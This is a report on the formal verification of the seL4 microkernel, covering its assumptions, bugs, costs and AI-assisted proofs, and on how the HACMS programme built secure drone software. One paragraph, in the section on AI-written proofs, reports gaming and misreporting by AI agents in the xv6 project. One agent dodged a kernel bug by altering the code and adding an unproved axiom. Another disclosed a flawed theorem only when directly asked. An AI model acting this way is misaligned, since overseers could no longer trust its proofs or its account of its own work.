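The full theorem also handles permitted flows, including indirect ones. A designer may want messages to go from a secret network to an encryption program and from there to the internet, but never directly from the secret network to the internet. The property that allows for such routes is called intransitive noninterference.

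Availability means that one program cannot deny others the memory or processor time they are entitled to. Klein and colleagues argue that the two properties together also give most of this, because isolated partitions cannot take each other's resources. Programs also need a limit on how long a kernel call can take, which refinement does not provide. The team used a separate tool to calculate an upper limit for every system call on particular older Arm processors.

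The seL4 Foundation's *Known caveats in the seL4 API and implementation* lists correct configuration as an additional assumption of the security proofs. For example, if a designer gives two partitions write access to the same memory, each can read what the other writes there, even though the kernel is behaving exactly as specified.

To help designers configure systems correctly, the seL4 team created capDL, a language for describing which program holds which capabilities. They proved a connection between these descriptions and the high-level security policies, and verified a program that sets up a system to match its description. This reduces the risk of misconfiguration, but a person still has to choose the right policy.

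### Designing a kernel for proof

Kernel programmers usually start from the hardware and work up, because that gives the best performance, while specialists in formal methods prefer to start from a simple mathematical model and work down. The Haskell prototype was a compromise that both could read. The kernel designers connected it to a hardware simulator and ran real programs on it, while the formal methods specialists imported it into Isabelle and began to reason about it. Both groups could ask for changes before anyone had written the final C code.

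Invariants influenced the design most. Around 80 per cent of the properties that the team proved in verifying the design concerned preserving them. Proving an invariant about a list takes a lot of work because the team must show that no code in the kernel breaks it, including code that has nothing to do with the list. The team therefore kept the kernel's top-level global data very small, at five arrays, two integers and four pointers. Most system calls first check the request without changing anything, then carry it out in a phase that cannot fail. The kernel therefore never has to undo a half-finished operation, and the team did not have to prove that it undoes one correctly.

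The team moved difficult decisions out of the kernel, including how to allocate memory. A kernel normally decides how to share out memory for its own records. In seL4, programs hold capabilities for unused memory and ask the kernel to turn parts of it into particular objects. The team therefore had to prove only that the kernel does this safely, not that the memory is shared sensibly. The security proofs also depended on this choice, because it gives every piece of the kernel's memory an identifiable owner.

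Concurrency (activities that overlap in time) would have made the proofs much harder, so the team limited the verification to a single processor and kept device drivers out of the kernel. The kernel also ignores interrupts, which are signals from devices that need attention, for most of the time it is running. It checks for them only at a few chosen points in long operations. If one is waiting, the kernel stops the operation in an orderly state, handles the interrupt and restarts the operation. The restriction to one processor later became one of the main gaps in what the proofs cover.

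### How many bugs testing and proof found

The team's 2009 conference paper reports that the proof about the C code uncovered 160 bugs. Testing, early use and automatic code analysis had also found 16 of them, and only the proof found the other 144. Most were simple errors, such as typing mistakes and misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or made it vulnerable to attack.

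These figures are not a fair comparison of the two methods. The team planned from the start to rely on proof, and probably tested less than a company without one would have. The code was also new, and had not had years of use to expose its bugs. Still, skilled programmers working from a precise design made well over a hundred mistakes that their ordinary checks missed, in a kernel of fewer than 10,000 lines.

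The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) reports that recent proofs about the real-time version revealed several more bugs.

### What the proofs take for granted

The assumptions on the project's current list fall mostly in places where software meets hardware:

- **Hardware:** the processor and memory work as the formal model predicts, within their operating conditions, and nobody has tampered with them.
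- **Assembly code:** about 340 lines on Arm, written directly as machine instructions, correctly handle entry to the kernel, exit from it and direct access to hardware.
- **Caches and address translation:** the kernel correctly manages the processor's caches, which hold copies of recently used data, and its store of recent address translations. These operations do not otherwise affect the kernel's behaviour.
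- **Boot code:** about 1,200 lines start the kernel and leave it in a correct initial state.
- **Direct memory access:** no device overwrites the kernel's memory.

A network card can often use direct memory access to write to memory without going through the protection that the processor applies to ordinary programs. A faulty or hostile driver could therefore make the card overwrite the kernel. The seL4 Foundation says that engineers must verify the drivers of such devices. Many processors also have hardware that restricts which memory each device can reach, but the Foundation's *Verified Configurations* states that none of the verified versions take it into account.

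The project also admits that the proof is weaker in how it treats virtual memory, the mechanism that gives each program its own view of memory. It also affects how the kernel reaches its own data. The team worked out conditions under which this causes no trouble and proved that the kernel meets them, but Isabelle cannot confirm that the list is complete. The Foundation writes, "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions".

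The confidentiality theorem does not cover timing channels. Suppose two programs take turns on a processor and share its cache. When the first program uses a lot of memory, it pushes the second program's data out of the cache, which slows the second program's memory reads. The second program can measure this delay to get information about what the first did. The model behind the proof contains no caches and no clock, so the theorem cannot rule out this leak.

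The Sydney group has designed mechanisms called time protection to close these channels, and is working on proofs about them. The title of Sison's June 2026 talk, *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*, suggests that the proofs were still some way from complete.

By comparison, a mistake in Isabelle itself is a small worry. Only a small core of the program must be correct for its proofs to be sound, and a separate checker can confirm the proofs. The Foundation advises anyone who doubts the result to look at the assumptions about code and hardware instead.

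The release of 22 July 2026 fixed a bug that the proofs had missed because one of these assumptions, that cache operations were correct, was false. On 32-bit Arm, a program with enough rights could make part of memory inaccessible and then ask the kernel to perform a cache operation on it. The kernel did not check whether the memory was still accessible, and the whole system crashed. The bug was in every earlier release and affected verified versions. Systems built with the project's standard toolkits do not give their components the necessary rights directly, but a component that controls unused memory could create a program that has them.

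A second bug in verified Arm versions involved a processor register, which holds a single value. When the kernel switched between certain programs, it did not always save and restore the register correctly, so one program could overwrite another's value. Here too, the proofs had assumed that the switching was correct.

### What had been verified by 2026

seL4 has many versions, for different processors and with different features, and the proofs do not apply to all of them. The table combines *Verified Configurations* with later announcements in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* and the Foundation's statement about binaries. A dash means the project lists no completed proof. Hypervisor mode lets the kernel run whole operating systems, such as Linux, as guests.

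| Version | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, 32-bit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arm, 32-bit, hypervisor mode | Yes | – | – | – |
| Arm, 64-bit, hypervisor mode | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| RISC-V, 64-bit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| x86, 64-bit | Yes | – | – | – |
| RISC-V, 64-bit, real-time | Yes | – | – | – |
| Arm, 64-bit, real-time | In progress | – | – | – |

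Proofs for new processor architectures came years after those for the original. Heiser (2022), in *The seL4 Report*, dates the proof of the RISC-V version's C code to June 2020 and the proof of its binary to May 2021. The integrity proof followed in July 2021 and the confidentiality proof in December. For 64-bit Arm, Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, completed the confidentiality proof only in the second half of 2026.

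Even on these processors, a proof applies only to particular settings and boards. According to the seL4 Foundation's *sel4 verification*, 18 of 32 configurations had a proof in 2024, and the aim was to reach at least 90 per cent of existing configurations. Of the RISC-V boards in the seL4 Foundation's *Supported platforms*, only the HiFive Unleashed has a matching verified configuration. The shortcut for messages has no proof on x86, and the project lists the shortcut's verification on RISC-V as unfinished.

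A separate version of seL4 provides real-time support for mixed-criticality systems, in which vital and less important tasks share a processor and must not use each other's time. A car might run its brakes and entertainment system this way. Proofcraft finished the functional correctness proof for this version on RISC-V in 2026 and is adapting it to 64-bit Arm with DARPA funding. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* sets a target of the third quarter of 2027 for completing the proofs about the C code, presumably including those for the Arm version.

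The kernel can run on several processor cores at once, but the proof for this configuration is not yet complete. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes work on a multicore version and on the methods needed to reason about concurrency in a program of this size. The Foundation also plans a verified multikernel, which runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core and so avoids much of the difficulty.

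### "Unhackable" or empty?

The record does not support the word "hack-proof", which some of the press used for seL4 when it became open source. An attacker who takes over an application can read or change everything that application is allowed to, whatever the kernel does. Users may also be running a version with no proof. The July 2026 release fixed a flaw in one such x86 version that let a hostile guest system and the program managing it run their own code inside the kernel. The crash on 32-bit Arm is more damaging to the claim because it affected the version with the most complete set of proofs.

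In practice, one false assumption rarely undoes everything a proof establishes, though critics can cite the same crash to argue that the assumptions make the proof empty. Logically they are right, since a theorem with a false assumption guarantees nothing. But the cache bug did not bring back buffer overflows in the code for sending messages, and engineers could fix it with an additional check.

The proof also reduces how much code people have to examine by hand. According to the 2010 article, the kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and the proof takes 7,500 of them "out of the equation". The remaining 1,200 lines match the approximate size of the boot code. Reviewers can read that much code, and a few hundred lines of assembly, far more carefully than they could read the whole kernel. But these counts leave out the processor, which is far more complicated than seL4 and which the proof also assumes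 is correct.

The location of later bugs is perhaps the best evidence that the proof rules out real bugs. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) says its security fixes affect only parts or versions of the kernel without a proof. A crash reported in the Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) affected only unverified x86 versions. All three security flaws in the July 2026 release were in unverified versions or in code that the proofs assumed to be correct.

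Later in 2026 the developers audited the unproved code in verified versions and released further fixes, some for problems that the AI company Anthropic had reported. The audit provides little evidence about the proved code, because the developers were not looking for flaws there. The earlier releases provide better evidence, because the code has been public since 2014 and an attacker would gain most from a flaw in the part that every version shares.

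The critics' case is strongest for confidentiality. Only the confidentiality theorem assumes that the model includes every channel through which information can leak, and the seL4 project says it does not. If a hostile program shares a processor with valuable secrets, the designer still needs another defence against timing attacks. The integrity proof does not depend on that assumption, so it gives much better support to a designer who mainly wants to stop a hacked camera from interfering with the flight controls.

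## What the proof cost

The seL4 team spent 22 to 25 person-years designing and writing the kernel and proving its C code correct. Other published figures for the 2009 proof range from 11 to 30 person-years, mainly because they count different parts of the work.

### Counting person-years

The most detailed figures are in the 2014 article by Klein and colleagues. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, about two of them for the Haskell prototype and two person-months for the C code. The proof that the executable specification refines the abstract one took eight person-years, and the proof about the C code took three. The team spent another nine person-years on tools that other projects could reuse, such as libraries of proved facts and the framework for reasoning about C. The two specifications together took seven person-months.

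| Person-years | What the figure covers |
|---|---|
| 11 | The two refinement proofs |
| 13 | The proofs, plus the design and code of the kernel |
| 20 | The proofs, specifications and reusable tools, but not the kernel |
| 22 or 23 | All of this work |
| 25 | The team's own round figure for all of it |
| 25 to 30 | Ganssle's figure, which he gives for verification alone |

Fisher and colleagues give the same numbers, rounded and without the half person-year for specifications: 2 person-years for design and code, 11 for proof and 9 for tools. The figure of 25 person-years appears in Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, a web page about the proof as it stood in 2009, and includes design, documentation and implementation. The Air Force report's 25 person-years for functional correctness probably also include building the kernel. Klein and colleagues describe most of their numbers for this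 period as rough, conservative estimates, so a difference of two or three person-years between totals means little.

Many papers report that the proof took 20 person-years and is 200,000 lines long. Heiser, in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), calls this pairing "quite incorrect". The 200,000 lines include proofs that tools generated, while people wrote 165,000. The 20 person-years include nine spent on reusable tools, so the 165,000 lines should be paired with 11 person-years. Heiser's own group may have helped spread the error, because its statistics page describes all 200,000 lines as manually written. A table by Fisher and colleagues has a worse mismatch, with 13 person-years beside 480,000 lines. The 480,000 lines cover all the seL4 proofs and specifications by 2014, including later proofs that took extra time.

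By 2014, those later proofs had added about 8.5 person-years, bringing the total to about 31. Integrity took only 7.4 months, because the team could prove it on the abstract specification. The team estimated that a proof directly on the C code would have taken roughly ten times as long. Confidentiality took 40.7 months. The team spent 18.5 of those months updating the older proofs and removing the abstract specification's free choices, through which code could leak secrets. The proof about the binary took about two person-years.

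### Dollars per line

No source gives audited costs. Each multiplies person-years by an assumed cost of employing someone for a year, then divides by a number of lines. At $200,000 per person-year and 8,700 lines of C, the kernel and its two refinement proofs cost

13.2 × $200,000 / 8,700 ≈ $303 per line.

Adding the reusable tools gives

22.2 × $200,000 / 8,700 ≈ $510 per line.

Ganssle calculated about $700 per line. He used the same $200,000 per person-year, but multiplied it by 25 to 30 person-years and divided by only the 7,500 lines that the proof covers. Klein and colleagues give $362 per line for their full 22.7 person-years, which implies about $139,000 per person-year. Heiser gives "less than $400" in *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) and says this excludes the tools and proof libraries. He seems to have misremembered, since the $362 from Klein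 and colleagues includes them. Without them, it would be about $210.

The seL4 team often compares these figures with the cost of certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating product security. The scheme has seven levels, and certification at the sixth costs $1,000 per line of code by an industry rule of thumb. Even the seventh does not require a proof that links the code to the design. On these numbers, seL4 cost between a third and two thirds as much as a certificate that gives weaker assurance.

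The comparison is weak. The only product the team names in support of the rule is Green Hills' kernel, and its figure is the vendor's own estimate, so the rule may rest on a single case. The team's 2009 paper printed the figure as $10,000, which the 2014 article calls "an embarrassing typo", and Ganssle had repeated the wrong number by the time that article appeared. Green Hills' estimate also includes evaluation and certification, which the seL4 figures do not. A company whose customers insist on a certificate would have to pay for those as well as the proof.

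Klein and colleagues also claim that verified software costs only about twice as much as ordinary software. They estimate that doing the whole job again with a new kernel would take eight person-years, including six for the proof. They put an ordinary kernel of the same size at four person-years, using a program that predicts cost from the number of lines. But they actually spent 22.7 person-years, nearly six times the estimate for an ordinary kernel. The result also depends heavily on what counts as ordinary. Pistachio, an earlier research microkernel with no proof, took about six person-years. Ganssle gets "twenty times" by assuming that firmware costs $20 to $40 per line, while four person-years for 8,700 lines would come to $92 per line.

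Heiser has a good argument that such comparisons are unfair to seL4. They leave out costs after the code is finished. Developers of ordinary software go on paying to find and fix bugs for years, but the proved part of seL4 has needed little of this work.

### Why other proofs cost less

Teams working on other verified systems reported much less effort. CertiKOS is a hypervisor, a program that runs other operating systems as guests. FSCQ is a file system with a proof that it recovers correctly after a crash. Apart from the line counts for seL4, the figures come from the comparison by Fisher and colleagues.

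| System | Lines | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 of code, 165,000 of proof | 13 |
| CompCert | 42,000 of code and proof | 3 |
| CertiKOS | 2,000 of code, 18,500 of proof | 1 |
| FSCQ | 24,000 of code and proof | Under 5 |

The seL4 team wrote about 15,000 lines of proof per person-year, compared with about 14,000 lines of code and proof for CompCert and 20,000 for CertiKOS. FSCQ's developers wrote at least 4,800. These rates are only roughly comparable, because the projects used different proof assistants and counted lines differently. They suggest that seL4 took more work mainly because there was more to prove, rather than because the team worked slowly.

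One reason is the specification. The requirement that a compiler preserve a program's meaning is short, once somebody has defined the source and target languages. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) breaks CompCert's 42,000 lines into about 6,000 for the compiler, 4,000 for the meaning of its languages and 32,000 for the proof. A microkernel's requirements cannot be stated as briefly, because its specification has to describe the effect of every request on every kind of object.

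The structure of the code also affects how much work a proof takes. CompCert translates a program in more than ten separate passes, and its developer could prove each one correct on its own. In a microkernel, almost everything depends on everything else. Proving that invariants were preserved took more than six of the eight person-years that the team spent on seL4's first refinement proof.

Some of the systems that took less work to verify were also less finished. Fisher and colleagues call every system in their table except seL4 and CompCert a research prototype. CertiKOS was up to twice as slow as an unverified system on most benchmarks, and FSCQ ran at 80 per cent of the speed of a simple teaching file system. seL4 sent a message in 227 processor cycles, compared with 206 for an unverified kernel of the same family. Making code faster usually adds special cases, and each one needs its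 own proof.

Developers can also reduce the amount they have to prove by changing the programming language. Heiser's group designed Cogent, which translates programs into C and generates a proof that the translation is correct. Developers then only have to prove by hand that the Cogent program matches its specification. For two functions of a file system, this took 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4. Heiser warned against concluding much from such small pieces of code, and file systems are easier to divide into parts than microkernels. The Cogent file systems used about twice as much processor time as versions written in C.

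### Predicting the size of a proof

Researchers often compare systems by the number of lines of proof per line of code. Heiser calls this ratio meaningless and gives the example of a function that sorts a list. A weak specification might require only that the output has the right length and is in increasing order. A function that always returned 0, 1, 2 and so on would satisfy it. A full specification must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. The same sorting code can be proved correct against either specification, but the proof for the full one is longer.

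In 2015 Matichuk and colleagues studied the seL4 proofs and several other large ones, and found that the size of a proof grows roughly with the square of the size of the statement. Heiser extends this from single statements to whole specifications. If S is the size of the specification and P the size of the proof, then

P ≈ cS²

for some constant c. A specification twice as long would need about four times as much proof.

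In Heiser's own figures, the formula predicts the length of the proof fairly well for one other system and badly for another. seL4 has 4,900 lines of specification and 165,000 of proof. With the same c, SeKVM, a verified part of Linux's hypervisor with a specification of 1,700 lines, would have about 20,000 lines of proof, and it has 24,000. CertiKOS, in what is presumably a later and larger version, has a specification of 1,400 lines, so the formula predicts about 13,000 lines of proof, but it has 95,000. Concurrency may explain some of the difference, since CertiKOS runs on several processor cores, but its developers could not have planned a budget with this formula.

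The rule does help to explain why dividing a system into parts saves so much. Splitting a specification of size S into k equal, independent modules would reduce the proof to

k × c(S/k)² = cS²/k,

so ten modules would need a tenth of the proof. In practice the saving is smaller, because the modules need extra specifications where they meet and somebody has to prove that they work together. Heiser doubts that anyone could divide seL4 this way.

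### Keeping a proof up to date

In 1979 the computer scientists DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis predicted that maintenance would make program verification impractical. Real programs keep changing, they wrote, and there was no reason to think that verifying a modified program would be easier than verifying the original. If they were right, a public funder would have to pay for a new proof each time the program changed.

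After each change to the seL4 code, a server rechecks every proof and shows which ones have failed, so the team repairs only those. The effort depends less on the size of the change than on how many invariants it affects.

| Change to seL4 | Work on the kernel | Work on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About a day | 2 to 3 days |
| New system call that combines existing ones | A day | About a week at most |
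| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Reply capabilities | Under 5 per cent of the code | About 1 person-year |

Reply capabilities let a program answer a message once. The kernel creates and deletes them while delivering messages, which broke several invariants about how capabilities behave. Repairing the proofs took 17 per cent of the original proof effort, although the change affected less than 5 per cent of the code. The largest addition, in the third row, took 32 per cent of the effort spent up to then. This is a lot of work for a product whose features change every month, though much less than starting again.

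The team also leaves out some improvements to avoid the work of updating the proof. By 2014 the best unverified version of seL4 could send a message in 188 cycles, while the verified one needed 227. Klein and colleagues saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster code, but found that the remaining gains were often not worth another round of proof.

Automatic provers reduce the work of writing proofs but can make maintenance less predictable. Donaldson cites reports from Amazon Web Services about Dafny, a language whose tools try to prove programs correct automatically. Renaming a variable or making another unrelated edit could break a working proof because it changed the path of the prover's search. The problem grew as one Amazon team's code grew, and the team had to delay releases.

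### Language models that write proofs

Language models are well suited to writing proofs because a proof assistant rejects a wrong proof no matter who or what wrote it. Donaldson, who had moved from formal methods to testing because proofs did not scale, says the models' ability improved sharply in late 2025. He has since started a publicly funded project on AI-written proofs, so he has a stake in the idea.

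seL4 has become a common test for such models. Researchers take theorems from its proofs, remove the human proofs and ask a model to write new ones. An earlier study using GPT-4 succeeded on 27 per cent of 340 theorems. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a small model on explanations of individual proof steps. It proved 51.67 per cent of 660 theorems from across the project. The two sets of theorems are different, so the scores do not measure progress exactly. The model also received the definitions and earlier results it was likely to need.

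He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, combined a small model with a proof search. The model suggests many next steps in a proof, Isabelle tries them, and other tools discard any that lead to a statement with a counterexample. The search then continues from the most promising result. If it gets stuck, Isabelle's automatic prover tries to finish the proof. This method proved 77.6 per cent of about 2,800 theorems, compared with 40.3 per cent for the automatic prover alone.

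However, the method succeeded mostly on theorems with short proofs. The human proofs of the theorems it proved made up only 36.2 per cent of the lines in the test, and it succeeded on only about 20 per cent of theorems whose proofs had more than ten lines. He and colleagues also report a saving of 71.1 per cent in expert effort. They measured this by giving the program the opening lines of each human proof and counting how many it needed before it could finish, not by timing experts. In both studies people had already stated the theorems correctly and worked out which intermediate results would be useful, which was a large part of the original work.

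A kernel proof from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is much stronger evidence, because nobody had proved the theorems before. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level to verify the xv6 OS kernel*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to verify xv6, a small Unix-like system written for teaching. Such an agent can edit files, run the proof assistant (here Rocq, formerly called Coq), read the errors and try again for hours. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and the proof took 102 days, including the time to develop the method.

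The theorem covers multiple processor cores, boot code, direct memory access by devices, and crashes followed by a restart, all of which seL4's proofs leave out or assume. It applies to the compiled binary. But it is narrower than seL4's proofs in that it does not show that one program's secrets stay hidden from another, or that the system will ever finish what it is doing. xv6 already existed, and nobody had designed it for verification. Fisher and colleagues had concluded from earlier projects that people should not try to verify existing code, because it is so much harder than developing code and proof together.

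Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 prompts, half of them 13 words or fewer. They paid less than $3,000 for Claude subscriptions and also rented some virtual machines. Their own time was probably the largest cost, but they do not put a price on it. If both worked on nothing else for 102 days, they spent just over half a person-year. At $200,000 per person-year, the total would be about $115,000 excluding the virtual machines, or $17 per line of kernel code. At the same rate, the seL4 proof, specifications and tools come to $471 per line, excluding the cost of the kernel itself.

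Differences in accounting can't explain such a large gap, but the gap overstates what the agents saved. The researchers are experts in verifying systems, and they built on a published model of the processor and a mature method for reasoning about concurrency, neither of which the Sydney team had in 2004. The subscription price may not cover the cost of the computing. Even so, Heiser wrote in April 2025 that he did not expect anything really like seL4 to be verified at significantly lower cost any time soon, and the xv6 proof appeared less than 18 months later.

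Maintenance also took less work. Almost any change to the xv6 source moves addresses throughout the binary and breaks many proofs. The researchers updated the proof for a new version of the kernel 26 times, and the median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The longest they measured took 12.2 hours. None of these changes altered the design as deeply as reply capabilities did in seL4, so it isn't fair to compare these times with the full person-year that change took.

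The length of a proof no longer indicates much about its cost. The agents wrote about 1.27 million lines of Rocq. For the kernel, they wrote about 109 lines per line of code, compared with 19 for seL4. When the researchers later asked an agent to translate everything into Lean, another proof assistant, the Lean version was half as long.

If such costs became normal, the public-good problem would be much smaller for the proof itself. In the invented example of 20 vendors, each gained $0.5 million from the proof, so any one of them would pay for it alone if it cost $115,000. Every vendor would still need a specification it could trust.

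### The specification still needs people

Writing the two seL4 specifications took less than 3 per cent of the 20.5 person-years that the team spent on verification. That figure understates the work of specification, because the team worked out much of what the kernel should do during the proof. The first refinement proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one, and about half of these changes fixed bugs in the algorithms or design.

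Agents can reduce the work this process takes. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich were unsure of a specification, they asked an agent to prove it, expecting the proof to fail. From where it failed, they could tell which case they had overlooked. Strengthening an existing specification was still the slowest part of the project, because each attempt took about an hour and often revealed only one new problem.

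The agents were also poor at choosing what to describe. For the file system, they wrote specifications about individual disk blocks, which became so long that the agents could not finish the proofs. They completed the proofs after the researchers made them introduce files, directories and a directory tree. Several times, an agent kept adding theorems for days without getting closer to the goal. Each time, the researchers found that they had not fully understood the problem themselves and had to start again with a more precise request.

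An agent can also finish a proof of the wrong thing. One missed a bug in the kernel and got around it by changing the code and adding an unproved axiom. Near the end of the project, the researchers found that their crash-recovery theorem was worthless because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh disk. Rocq had accepted the proof because the theorem was true as stated. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, but it told the researchers only when they asked whether all the work was complete.

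People therefore have to read the final theorem and everything it depends on. For the theorem about what xv6 displays when a user types commands, they have to read 4,627 lines of definitions, almost as many as in seL4's abstract specification, and a processor model more than four times as long. The researchers ran 77 tests to compare their model of the machine with an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor, and found 35 discrepancies. In one, their model made the disk handle requests in order, although the emulator could reorder them. They had to correct the model and update the proof.

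Similar problems appeared in a project that used agents to write verified security software in Ada/SPARK, a programming language with an automatic prover. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) estimates that the cost of this assurance fell by a factor of roughly 20 to 40. But one component for encoding data passed the prover although it worked for only one set of parameters, and a function that derived encryption keys passed with values in the wrong order. The prover could not detect either error because the specifications did not exclude them. The developers had to rely on known test results, trials with other software and human review of the specifications.

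## How HACMS was organised and how its vehicles were built

The HACMS aircraft team could not afford a proof like seL4's for all the software in a helicopter. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (2018), report that Little Bird's mission computer, which handles the camera and communication with the ground, originally ran 87,000 lines of C++ on top of Linux. At seL4's $303 to $510 per line, a proof of that program alone would have cost $26 million to $44 million, and the team had US$18 million for all its work. It therefore proved a few small components correct, used cheaper methods to exclude common errors from much of the other code, and isolated software that it could not check.

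### Tool builders, vehicle makers and attackers

Kathleen Fisher, the computer scientist who started HACMS, presented the plan to possible bidders in February 2012. Her slides, in DARPA's *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) Proposers’ Day* (2012), divide the work among five kinds of contractor:

- Vehicle experts would choose a military vehicle, explain it to the researchers and apply their tools to it.
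- Operating-system researchers would build tools for producing verified system software.
- Control researchers would do the same for the software that steers a vehicle.
- Integrators would combine the tools and the finished components.
- A red team would attack the results.

DARPA planned to group the first four kinds into teams, each of which had to produce a vehicle. The teams would not compete, and DARPA did not expect to drop any contractor between phases. This made it easier for the teams to share code. It also removed a common form of pressure on contractors, though deadlines and the red team provided some. The plan required working vehicles in the seventeenth month of each 18-month phase and the red team's assessment a month later. In the first phase, the aircraft team delivered its quadcopter after 16 months, which left the red team six weeks.

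An attack would count as successful if the red team ran its own code on a vehicle, made the sensors deliver false values or stopped the users from completing their mission. The attackers had no physical access but knew everything about the design, including the source code. Fisher and colleagues explain that the programme concentrated on remote attacks because one attacker can use them against many vehicles at once. The programme also assumed that the hardware was correct, as seL4's proofs do. Under the plan, the red team was to focus on components HACMS contractors had built, so old code left in a vehicle would get less attention. The attackers reported the flaws they found so that the developers could fix them in the next version.

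Each team worked on two vehicles. The aircraft team had an open-source quadcopter and the Little Bird helicopter. Every researcher in the programme could study and change the quadcopter, but Little Bird was open only to people whose organisations had a connection with it. Researchers developed their methods on the quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to Little Bird. Under DARPA's plan, the tool builders needed no security clearance, and the vehicle experts had to give them unclassified problems to practise on. These rules must have made it easier to include a research institute in Sydney.

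The arrangement also addressed a weakness of the secure operating systems of the 1970s, which research contractors had developed without a manufacturer to continue the work. Boeing was under contract from the start of HACMS, so DARPA would find out during the programme if Boeing's engineers could not use the tools.

### What the programme cost

The aircraft team's project, Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models (SMACCM), cost an average of $4 million a year for 4.5 years. Trade reports give a total of $60 million for HACMS as a whole, but DARPA's budget documents suggest that this is too low.

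DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2013), part of its budget request for 2014, lists $8.25 million for HACMS in the 2012 fiscal year, $16.06 million in 2013 and $23.12 million in 2014, a total of $47.4 million. The 2014 fiscal year ended in September 2014, when the programme still had about two years and seven months to run. If the whole programme had cost $60 million, only $12.6 million would have been left, or less than $5 million a year. SMACCM alone cost almost that much a year, and DARPA also had to pay the ground team and the red team.

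The total was therefore probably well above $60 million, unless DARPA cut the programme sharply. However, the amounts for 2013 and 2014 are requests, not spending, and only later budgets could confirm the total. DARPA had also moved part of HACMS into a separate programme that looked for hidden malicious functions in commercial equipment, and requested another $24 million for that work in 2013 and 2014. An estimate from before the split would cover different research.

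### Building the quadcopter's software

The team assumed that an authorised user may give any command, even one that destroys the aircraft, because the designers cannot know what a military operator will need to do. It also assumed that attackers can always jam the radio. The security requirements therefore mainly covered which messages the quadcopter should obey and what it should do if it lost contact. For example, it had to execute only well-formed commands from its ground station.

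The original quadcopter ran one large program, with no real-time operating system and no security. In the first six months, the researchers fitted a more powerful processor and separated the flight software from the details of the hardware. They could then replace the old code piece by piece.

Galois wrote the new flight-control and communication code in its language Ivory. C lets a program calculate a memory address and write to it, even if the address is invalid. Ivory does not allow such calculations and has no null pointers. Every array has a fixed length, and a program cannot request more memory while it runs. Ivory also restricts conversions between types of number. An unsigned byte holds values from 0 to 255, and a C program that puts 300 into one will usually store 44 without warning. An Ivory programmer has to specify what value to use when the number does not fit.

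Programmers can write Haskell code that generates Ivory code, which avoids much of the repetition these restrictions would otherwise cause. For example, the quadcopter estimates its position and movement by combining readings from several sensors. The programmers described this calculation as matrix operations, and the tools turned it into C much like what an expert would write by hand. Ivory doesn't ensure that the formulas are right, so a program written in it can still make a vehicle turn left when it should turn right.

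A companion language, Tower, describes the software's tasks and the connections between them. The Tower compiler uses this description to generate both the C code that connects the tasks and a model of the system in AADL, the Architecture Analysis and Design Language. An AADL model records the processors, tasks, networks and permitted flows of data, but not the code inside each component.

NICTA's eChronos, a small real-time operating system, scheduled the tasks. It runs on simple processors without memory protection, so a stray write in one task could corrupt any other. seL4 could not prevent this because it needs hardware that these processors lack. The team therefore had to rely on Ivory to prevent stray writes on the flight computer.

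Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota built two tools to analyse the AADL models. Resolute constructs an assurance case, a structured argument that breaks a claim into smaller claims and links them to evidence. For example, the claim that the quadcopter executes only unmodified commands from its ground station requires that the encryption is correct and that every command passes through decryption on its way to the motors. Resolute checks the second condition by following the connections in the model, but the evidence about the encryption has to come from elsewhere. If a designer changes the model, Resolute rebuilds the argument. The other tool, AGREE, proves properties of how the components behave together.

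The last tool, Trusted Build, generated the remaining connecting code and the operating system settings, then assembled the software that went onto the vehicle. With Isabelle/HOL, the team verified the code that Trusted Build used to pass messages between programs on seL4, but the rest of the tool had no proof.

### Adding seL4 and Linux

In the second phase, the researchers gave the quadcopter a second computer so that its design matched Little Bird's. The flight computer kept the aircraft stable, while the new mission computer communicated with the ground. The mission computer ran seL4, with Linux as a guest in one partition. The Linux guest contained the WiFi software and a camera program that found objects of a chosen colour, and it represented the old, unverified software in real vehicles.

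*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) explains how the layout protects the flight computer. A single cryptography component holds the keys and checks commands from the ground. Only this component can send messages to the software that controls the link to the flight computer. Linux can send image data to the cryptography component but cannot read its memory. An attacker who takes over Linux can therefore send false images, but cannot obtain the keys or send commands to the flight computer. This protection assumes that the cryptography component works correctly and that the kernel enforces the boundaries between components.

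A system of this size contains tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, too many for people to configure by hand without mistakes. The Sydney group's CAmkES framework generates the configuration from a short description of the components and their connections. It also generates Isabelle proofs that the configuration allows only those connections. In 2018, the proofs about communication code still covered only one kind of connection, and the proof about the program that sets up the system applied to a detailed model of that program, not to its code.

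### How proofs about components combine

AGREE uses assume-guarantee contracts, which state what each component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs if those assumptions hold. Engineers can then prove properties of the whole system from the contracts, without examining each component's code.

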